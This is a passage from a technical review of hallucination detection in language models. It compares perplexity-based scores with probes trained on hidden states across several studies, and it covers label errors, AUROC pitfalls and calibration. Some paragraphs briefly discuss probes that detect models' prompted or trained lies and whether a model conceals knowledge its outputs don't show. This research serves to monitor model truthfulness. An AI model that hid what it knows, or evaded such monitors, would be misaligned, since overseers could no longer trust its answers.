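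### Checking the judge

To find out which labels to trust, Janiak and colleagues had three people assess 200 of Mistral's answers. Of the answers that word overlap labelled false, people agreed on only 40 percent, compared with 74 percent for the judge. Both methods caught 96 percent of the answers that people considered false. (One passage in the paper credits word overlap with high precision, but the table gives 0.401.)

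Janiak and colleagues deliberately chose cases where the two methods disagreed, so these percentages don't describe typical answers. The methods can't have disagreed on all 200, though, because then exactly one of them would have flagged each false answer, and the two catch rates would add up to 100 percent.

The judge's mistakes also affect the measured AUROC. Let a be the share of answers labelled false that are really correct, and b the share labelled correct that are really false. If the mistakes are unrelated to the detector's score, then

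measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If a is 0.26, as in the human check, and b is 0.05, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.71. Random labelling mistakes like these make a useful detector look weaker. Mistakes that depend on length can raise or lower its measured AUROC, because length also affects the likelihood score.

The test needs a rule for scoring refusals. Janiak and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination, while Li and colleagues leave it out. The choice can matter a lot because models may refuse often. Llama refused 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions when the prompt included example answers but not the Wikipedia passages the questions were about. Refusals aren't false statements, and a simple text search can find most of them, so it is better to exclude them from the AUROC and report how many there were.

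### Length and wording as controls

Length remains informative even with the judge's labels, because false answers tended to be longer. Janiak and colleagues tried three controls: the length of the answer, the average length of ten sampled answers, and how much those ten lengths varied. These AUROCs are averages over three question sets, with example answers in the prompt and the judge's labels:

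| Score | Answers generated | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length | 1 | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length | 10 | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length | 10 | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.773 | 0.732 |

For Llama, perplexity beat every length control and was slightly ahead of semantic entropy. For Mistral, counting the tokens in one answer worked better than perplexity, and average length came within 0.02 of semantic entropy. EigenScore, a detector that measures how much hidden states differ between samples, correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so length may account for much of what it measures.

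A detector in a product can use answer length if it helps, but a test of the likelihood score should measure what the score adds beyond length. One way is to fit one classifier on length alone and another on length and likelihood, then compare their AUROCs on new answers. Another is to compute AUROC only from pairs of false and correct answers of about the same length. If perplexity's advantage disappears within those pairs, the advantage came mostly from length.

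A benchmark that supplies the answers also needs a wording control. A simple version is a classifier trained on the answers' text without the questions or references. If it does better than chance on new items, the wording partly predicts the label. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a detector's result as suspect if it isn't at least 0.05 above their text control, and they acknowledge that a detector that passes may still rely on wording. The rule can also be unfair, since two detectors with the same AUROC can catch different errors. Measuring the gain from combining the detector with the control would show whether the detector adds anything.

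### Intervals and the direction of the score

An AUROC from a small test can be far from the value a larger test would give. Li and colleagues estimated this uncertainty with a bootstrap. From the test answers, they drew false and correct ones separately, with replacement, recalculated the AUROC, and repeated this 1,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results forms the interval. For perplexity with Llama-3.2-3B, the intervals were:

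| Questions | Test answers | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1,964 | 0.83 | 0.81 to 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 154 | 0.56 | 0.46 to 0.64 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 33 | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.77 |

The HumanEval result is compatible with both a good detector and one that ranks answers backwards. The intervals also leave out other sources of variation, such as different labels or a new set of generated answers. To compare two detectors, a researcher should use the same resampled questions for both and compute an interval for the difference, because the same hard questions affect both scores.

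Li and colleagues chose each score's direction on the test set, which makes weak detectors look better. If a useless score gets an AUROC of 0.45, reversing it gives 0.55. Judging by the width of the intervals, a useless score chosen this way would average about 0.54 on the TruthfulQA test and 0.60 on HumanEval, so perplexity's 0.56 and 0.53 are not evidence that it works on either. Researchers should fix the direction of a likelihood score in advance, with low likelihood as the warning sign, so that a reversed ranking shows up as an AUROC below 0.5.

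Another common check is to shuffle the labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu did this 30 times and reported an average AUROC close to 0.5, but any score would average about 0.5 on shuffled labels. The shuffled AUROCs are useful for testing whether the real AUROC is higher than nearly all of them, but doing that well takes far more than 30 shuffles.

### Recall at a low false-alarm rate

Most users can tolerate only a few false alarms, so they need to know how many errors the detector catches at a strict threshold. The researcher uses separate answers to set the threshold so that the detector flags, for example, 5 percent of the correct ones. They then report the share of false answers it catches in the test set and its actual false-alarm rate there. With 500 correct answers in the test set, that rate is uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way, and with 100, by about 4.

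AUROC can't replace this number, because two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of false answers. If the scores of correct and false answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 catches about 43 percent of false answers at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. In the earlier example, where 30 percent of errors scored exactly like correct answers and the rest were easy to spot, the AUROC was also 0.85, but the detector caught 71.5 percent of false answers at the same false-alarm rate.

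Under the same bell-curve assumption, the AUROC of 0.584 for Mistral corresponds to catching 9 percent of false answers, and the 0.789 for Llama to catching 31 percent. Li and colleagues' metrics include the false-alarm rate at which a detector catches 95 percent of errors. This metric is less useful for a weak detector, because one with an AUROC of 0.789 would have to flag about 69 percent of correct answers to catch that many errors. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common errors are.

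### Why the baseline's rank differs between studies

In PARALLAX, the mean log-probability was among the weakest of the 22 methods. Li and colleagues' benchmark, OpenHalDet, gives it a much better position. They ran 16 detectors, one of them in two versions, on 17 datasets with four models. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and every detector scored the same ones. These are perplexity's AUROCs on a selection of tasks, with its average and rank over all 17 datasets:

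| Task | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Answers from supplied documents (RAGTruth) | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Mathematics | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Code | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Choosing and calling software tools | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
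| Average over 17 datasets | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Rank among 17 detectors | 10th | 5th | 5th | 6th |

A study that used only TriviaQA would make perplexity look far better than one that used only summaries. Perplexity's ranking also depends on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, only four classifiers trained on hidden states had a higher average than perplexity. With the smaller Llama, several methods that compare sampled answers also did better, but they required much more computation. In a separate timing test on that model, perplexity took 4.5 seconds for 100 answers and semantic entropy took 444 seconds.

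Competing detectors with the same name can also differ between studies. MIND was designed to learn from hidden states without human labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained it on labels derived from entropy, and it scored between 0.48 and 0.67. Li and colleagues trained it on answers labelled correct or false, and it averaged between 0.74 and 0.76. The second study therefore compared perplexity with a stronger version of MIND.

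Two studies can rank detectors differently even when they use the same model, questions and judge. Janiak and colleagues and Li and colleagues both tested Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Without example answers in the prompt, Janiak and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.79 for perplexity and 0.83 for semantic entropy, while Li and colleagues found 0.91 for perplexity and 0.71 for semantic entropy. Refusals can't explain much of the difference, since Janiak and colleagues counted only 39 among 3,842 answers. Li and colleagues used five samples instead of ten, a different prompt, and their own choice of model for deciding which answers mean the same thing. Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them reversed the ranking. A researcher who proposes a new detector should therefore run the likelihood score on the same saved answers and labels,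 because an AUROC copied from another study could be off by more than the claimed improvement.

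## Comparison with classifiers trained on hidden states

In the 2026 OpenHalDet benchmark, only four detectors beat perplexity on average with Llama-3.1-8B, and all four were classifiers trained on hidden states. Some researchers have concluded from results like this that a model's hidden states contain information about truth that its output probabilities lack. But the classifiers also learn from labelled examples, which perplexity doesn't use, so part of their lead could come from the labels.

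### Training a probe

A researcher starts with answers labelled correct or false and saves one hidden state for each, from a chosen layer and a chosen token. If h is that hidden state, a linear probe computes

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where q is the estimated probability that the answer is correct, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. With z equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a false one, the loss is

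−z ln q − (1 − z) ln(1 − q)

Training reduces the average loss in small steps. For a single answer, a step of size η subtracts η(q − z)h from the weights and η(q − z) from b.

The toy hidden state from earlier, (0.2, −1.5, 0.7), gave q = 0.97 with weights (1, −2, 0.5) and b = 0. If that statement was false, a step of size 0.1 changes the weights to about (0.98, −1.85, 0.43) and b to about −0.10, which lowers q to 0.96. Thousands of such steps, each for a different answer, turn w into a direction that separates correct answers from false ones.

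Researchers choose the layer that performs best on a validation set, then measure AUROC on held-out answers. A hidden state in a model with about 7 billion parameters typically has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe must fit 4,097 values, while the likelihood score requires no fitting. Some probes fit many more values. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes miss nonlinear patterns and reports better detection with small neural networks.

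### Early probes

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced SAPLMA, the probe that PARALLAX later tested. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements. They then trained a small neural network on the hidden state at the end of each sentence, using five topics for training and the sixth for testing. Average accuracy was 71 percent with OPT-6.7b and 83 percent with Llama-2-7b. For OPT, they also compared a statement's probability after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that". Labeling each statement according to the higher probability was correct only 56 percent of the time.

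Azaria and Mitchell argued that a sentence's probability is a weak signal of truth because it depends heavily on the sentence's length and on how common its words are. Some of their examples, with OPT:

| Sentence | True? | Probability | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Humans don't need water" | no | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |
| "H2O is water, which is essential for humans" | yes | 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.90 |
| "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" | yes | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.99 |
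| The same, with "Durant" misspelled | yes | 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.71 |
| "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" | yes | 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.05 |

The language model assigns the false sentence about water 400,000 times the probability of the true one. SAPLMA does much better on that pair and on the misspelling, though the rare word "basketeer" causes errors for it too.

This is a good argument against using likelihood to check sentences that someone else wrote, but it is weaker for a model's own answers. Azaria and Mitchell collected 245 sentences that OPT wrote, and SAPLMA's best AUROC on them was 0.76, but they didn't report a likelihood score for those sentences. A classifier trained on the output of BERT, a separate language model given only the text, scored 0.60, so some of SAPLMA's signal may have come from the wording.

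Azaria and Mitchell argued that SAPLMA couldn't simply be memorising its training data. When they shuffled the labels, it reached only 62.5 percent accuracy on the training sentences, compared with 86.4 percent using the real labels. I don't find this convincing, because they trained the network for only five passes over the data, and its first layer alone has about a million weights. Longer training might have let it memorise the shuffled labels as well.

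Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. For each yes/no question, they made one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". They subtracted the average hidden state of each group, so that the probe couldn't just detect those two words. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two texts, training minimises

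(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second term stops the probe from giving every answer a probability of 0.5. If the probe outputs 0.8 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", the loss is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The final probability for "yes" is the average of 0.8 and 1 − 0.3, which is 0.75.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe found by this search was right 71.2 percent of the time. Choosing the answer with the higher output probability was right 62.8 percent of the time, or 67.2 percent after an adjustment that made both answers equally common. However, the probe's accuracy on each test was calculated using whichever assignment of "true" and "false" to its outputs gave the higher score, so even a useless probe would score a little above 50 percent.

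Contrast-consistent search compared best with output probabilities when the prompt was misleading. After a prefix of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's output probabilities (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of the search rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The prefix had little effect on most of the other models' outputs. Probes have since done less well on lies that models learned in training. The best probe in the study by Cooney and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 0.65.

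*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proved that a probe can minimize the loss used in contrast-consistent search by tracking an arbitrary feature. For example, a probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" whenever a question mentions an animal, and the reverse for all other questions. Its loss would be 0, although it ignores whether the answers are true. In experiments, contrast-consistent search and similar methods sometimes found another prominent feature of the text instead of knowledge.

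### Probes and likelihood on the same answers

Orgad and colleagues compared supervised probes with output scores on answers that the models had written themselves. They removed refusals and had a language model find the answer tokens in each reply. They trained each linear probe on answers from the same dataset as the test answers. One dataset, Winobias, tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to work out whom a pronoun refers to. These are the AUROCs for two instruction-tuned models:

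| Detector | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | Mistral-7B, Winobias | Mistral-7B, Math | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B, Winobias | Llama-3-8B, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, whole reply | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Minimum score, answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True), answer tokens | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
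| Probe, end of reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, answer tokens | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe on the answer tokens was best in every column, but its lead over the minimum score ranged from 0.04 to 0.39. The lead was largest on Winobias, where the output scores were close to chance, and small for Llama on the other two datasets.

Much of a probe's apparent advantage can come from the choice of tokens. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the best probe beat the mean over the whole reply by 0.25, but it beat the minimum over the answer tokens by only 0.10. That minimum score also did better than a probe at the end of the reply. (The study calls these scores "logits". If they are raw logits, the comparison may understate the likelihood score, because a raw logit doesn't reflect how high the other tokens' logits were.)

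The probes at the end of the question read the hidden state before the model has written any of its answer. On TriviaQA with Mistral, such a probe did about as well as the minimum score, and on Winobias it reached 0.82. A probe can evidently perform fairly well by recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong. If a model follows stereotypes, for instance, it will make most of its mistakes on sentences where the stereotype points to the wrong person. A probe trained on Winobias could learn to recognise those sentences, which would be little help on other datasets.

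To see how general the signal was, Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most of Mistral's AUROCs were above 0.5, but the transferred probes rarely beat the minimum score on the answer tokens, and some did worse, even though the researchers reversed a probe's ranking whenever that raised its AUROC. The results are therefore weak evidence of a universal signal for truth. Transfer worked better between tasks that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA and questions about film roles.

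### What the labels contribute

For true/false questions, the output probabilities already amount to a linear probe. If u_true and u_false are the rows of the output matrix that produce the logits for "true" and "false", then

ln p(true) − ln p(false) = (u_true − u_false) · h

because the denominator of the softmax cancels. The weights u_true − u_false come from the model's ordinary training. A researcher who fits new weights to labelled examples, using the same hidden state, can always match the loss of the original weights on those examples and will usually improve on it. A probe that beats P(True) may therefore just have better weights for the task.

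Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared output probabilities with probes in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two early open models, on yes/no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions with two options (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK). The table shows the percentage correct, with a dash where combining the two methods didn't improve on the probe:

| Questions | Model | Output probabilities | Probe | Both combined |
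|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT-2 XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-2 XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT-2 XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probes were more accurate in all six comparisons. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on labelled questions and answers. Its new output probabilities were 6.9 percent more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 percent more accurate on CREAK, but the probe was still 1.7 percent more accurate on BoolQ. This shows that outputs can be as accurate as a probe when both are trained with labels. It doesn't show that the original outputs contained the missing information, because fine-tuning changes the whole model.

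A more direct test trains one classifier on output probabilities and another on hidden states, using the same labels. Cooney and colleagues did this in 2026 with models' replies to follow-up questions, and the log-probability classifier was slightly better at detecting prompted lies than the hidden-state classifier. PARALLAX made a similar comparison on HaluBench, where a probe scored 0.91, a classifier trained on several log-probability statistics scored 0.76, and the mean log-probability scored 0.56.

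Labels can help a classifier find information in the hidden states, but they can't add information that isn't there. Burns and colleagues trained logistic regression on hidden states with labels and got 83.7 percent accuracy. This was 12.5 points higher than their unsupervised search of the same hidden states, which was 4 points more accurate than the adjusted outputs. The study doesn't show how much labels would have helped a classifier trained only on the outputs.

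The method for separating likelihood from length would also work here. A researcher could train one classifier on several output features and another on the same features plus the hidden state, then compare the two on new questions.

### Calibration and disagreement

Another possible explanation is that probes are better calibrated. Liu and colleagues found that the probes' confidence closely matched their accuracy, while the output probabilities were poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK.

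Poor calibration can reduce accuracy even when a model ranks claims well. Suppose a model's log-odds for "true" are 2 too high for every claim. The ranking is unchanged, but the model will accept false claims whose log-odds should have been between −2 and 0. Raising the threshold from 0 to 2 fixes this. The adjustment by Burns and colleagues did roughly the same thing without labels, and it raised the accuracy of the outputs by 4.4 points, more than half of the 8.4-point gap between the raw outputs and the unsupervised search.

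A uniform bias like this doesn't change AUROC, so it can't explain a probe's higher AUROC. But a probe could achieve a higher AUROC by correcting a bias that varies by subject.

Liu and colleagues also examined cases where the outputs and the probe disagreed. In their opening example, a model answers "yes" with probability 0.70 when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while the probe gives that answer only a 0.10 chance of being correct. If most disagreements were like this, they might suggest that the model had the right answer and was concealing it.

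Such confident contradictions were rare. Liu and colleagues divided the probability that each method gave to the correct answer into thirds. In most disagreements, at least one method's probability fell in the middle third. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. The outputs on CREAK were no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the results.

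The two methods were also right about different questions. On BoolQ and SciQ, the outputs were right where the probe was wrong nearly as often as the reverse. A weighted average of their probabilities beat the probe alone in four of the six cases. Averaging can correct the probe's mistakes. If the outputs give the correct answer a probability of 0.90 and the probe gives it 0.45, the equally weighted average is 0.675, and the combined method gets the question right. The improvement suggests that the probe didn't capture all the useful information in the outputs.

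### Knowledge missing from the outputs

The remaining explanation is that hidden states distinguish correct answers from false ones in ways that the outputs don't. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tests this by comparing different answers to the same question, so a probe can't pass the test by detecting hard questions.

They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a scoring method S. If A is the set of correct answers to question q and B the set of plausible wrong ones, then

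K = (number of pairs, one from A and one from B, in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (|A| × |B|)

"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" (Gekhman et al., 2025) compares a linear probe on a model's hidden states with three external scoring methods: the answer's probability, the same probability normalised for length, and P(True). Each method is measured by K, the fraction of pairs of correct and incorrect answers to a question in which the correct answer scores higher. K is like an AUROC within a single question, except that ties count as failures. Gekhman et al. say that a model has hidden knowledge if the probe's average K is significantly higher than that of every external method.

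The researchers used about 1,700 questions on four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. For each question, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each generated 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and one greedy answer. Another language model marked the answers as right or wrong, and the researchers added the reference answer if it wasn't among them. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly by pairing a correct greedy answer with a wrong sampled answer to the same question.

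One of the questions asked which company produced the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are Gemma's scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | almost 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
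| BMW engines | no | almost 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma was strongly biased toward "BMW" and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

The probe had a higher average K than every external method for all three models and all four relations. Its relative improvement over the best external method averaged 40 percent, and was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama. In about 9 percent of questions, the model had never generated the reference answer, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one.

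This is the best evidence here that probes detect information the outputs don't reveal, but it is limited. P(True) was the best external method in every setting and came fairly close to the probe for Llama, so much of the knowledge missing from an answer's probability appears when the model grades the answer. The probe was also trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, while P(True) had none, and fine-tuning P(True) on the same labels might have closed more of the gap. The added reference answers came from a database, while the answers they were compared with were sampled, so a probe that scores neatly written names higher could have had an advantage.

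A high K also doesn't guarantee a good detector of false statements. In the Volvo example, the probe gave the correct answer "Volvo" a score of only 0.08. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged both "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" as false.

Gekhman and colleagues gained little accuracy by using the probe to choose among sampled answers. Greedy answers were right 21.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 22.3 percent for the most probable sampled answer and 23.7 percent for the one the probe scored highest. Adding the reference answer whenever it was missing from the samples would have raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0 percent. But the samples already included at least one correct answer for about 44 percent of the questions, so the probe often failed to choose a correct answer when one was available.

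Orgad and colleagues earlier found a similar mismatch with 30 samples per question. For some types of error, using the probe to choose the answer raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points. The gains were largest when the model showed no preference for the correct answer.

Hidden states seem to contain less information about errors that a model makes repeatedly. Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to predict how a model would answer each question over 30 samples. The probes identified questions that received many different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67. A likelihood score is also most likely to miss these repeated errors.

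### Negated and reworded statements

Probes share some of the weaknesses of likelihood. According to Bürger and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier failed on negated statements. It had been trained only on affirmative sentences, so it may partly have learned to recognise likely text, like the probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on their "likely" dataset.

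Adding negated sentences to the training data can fix this failure, but other changes in wording still cause problems. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or reordering their words to resemble the speech of Yoda in *Star Wars*. They used average perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each version was, then tested how well three methods separated true statements from false ones.

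On Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, P(True), a linear probe and a small neural network all had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B before any changes. All three got worse as perplexity rose. P(True), an output score, declined fastest even though its prompt included six worked examples. Its slope was −0.64, compared with −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the neural network.

Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version, so the decline isn't just a failure to transfer from ordinary sentences to strange ones. They conclude that the model's representation of truth depends on familiar wording. Some alterations, such as heavy typing errors or bad machine translation, may also have removed information needed to judge the statement. Accuracy also declined for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form, so the problem isn't limited to facts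 the model lacks.

The comparison didn't include a plain likelihood score, which would have been at a clear disadvantage. Perplexity was the measure of how unfamiliar the text was, so every typing error would directly affect a score based on perplexity, whether the statement was true or false.

### Long answers

All of these tests used short answers or single statements. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested probes on replies of several paragraphs that mix true and false details. They asked models for as many specific names, dates and citations as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, then searched the web for each one and labelled it as supported or not.

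Their probe gives every token a probability of belonging to a false detail, and the score for a name or date is the highest value among its tokens. They combined perplexity and entropy over tokens in the same way, so perplexity here ranks details by their least likely token. They also trained a stronger kind of probe using LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers. A LoRA probe can change the hidden states to make false details easier to detect, at the risk of changing what the model writes. These are the AUROCs with Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B:

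| Test | Model | Perplexity | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual replies | 8B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Long factual replies | 70B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical replies | 8B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Long medical replies | 70B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 8B | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
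| TriviaQA | 70B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 8B | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics | 70B | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On long replies, the linear probe beat the best output score by 0.09 to 0.22, but on TriviaQA with the smaller model, it lost to plain entropy, which needs no training. The probes' training data didn't include the medical or mathematical questions. The linear probe kept its lead on the medical ones, which suggests that it learned more than the peculiarities of one dataset.

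Claude's labels contain many mistakes, though. When Obeso and colleagues inserted errors into Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 80.6 percent of them but also flagged 15.8 percent of the correct details. If its labels were equally unreliable in the main test, and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's score, even a perfect detector would score an AUROC of at most about 0.82. The best probes scored about 0.90, so either the labels were better in the main test or the probes partly learned to predict Claude's mistakes.

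The second possibility is plausible because Claude also labelled the training data, and Obeso and colleagues counted a detail as false if Claude couldn't find enough information about it. A true but obscure detail could therefore be labelled false in both training and testing, and a probe that had learned to flag obscure names would score well. The likelihood score was not trained on these labels.

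The LoRA probes also worked on text from other models, with AUROCs usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from their own model. Probes from larger models did better regardless of which model wrote the text. This suggests that the probes mostly assess whether a detail is plausible, as an outside fact-checker would, and rely little on the writing model's uncertainty. The probes outperform likelihood on long replies, but if they work this way, that isn't good evidence that the writing model had unused information about its own mistakes.

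Probes trained only on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 lower on long replies than probes trained on long replies, so easily obtained labels from short questions weren't enough. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent on long factual replies, perplexity caught 30 to 36 percent of the false details, linear probes 59 to 65 percent, and LoRA probes 68 to 72 percent. Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop a model mid-answer and have it decline when the score got too high. Reducing errors substantially this way meant losing about half of the correct answers.
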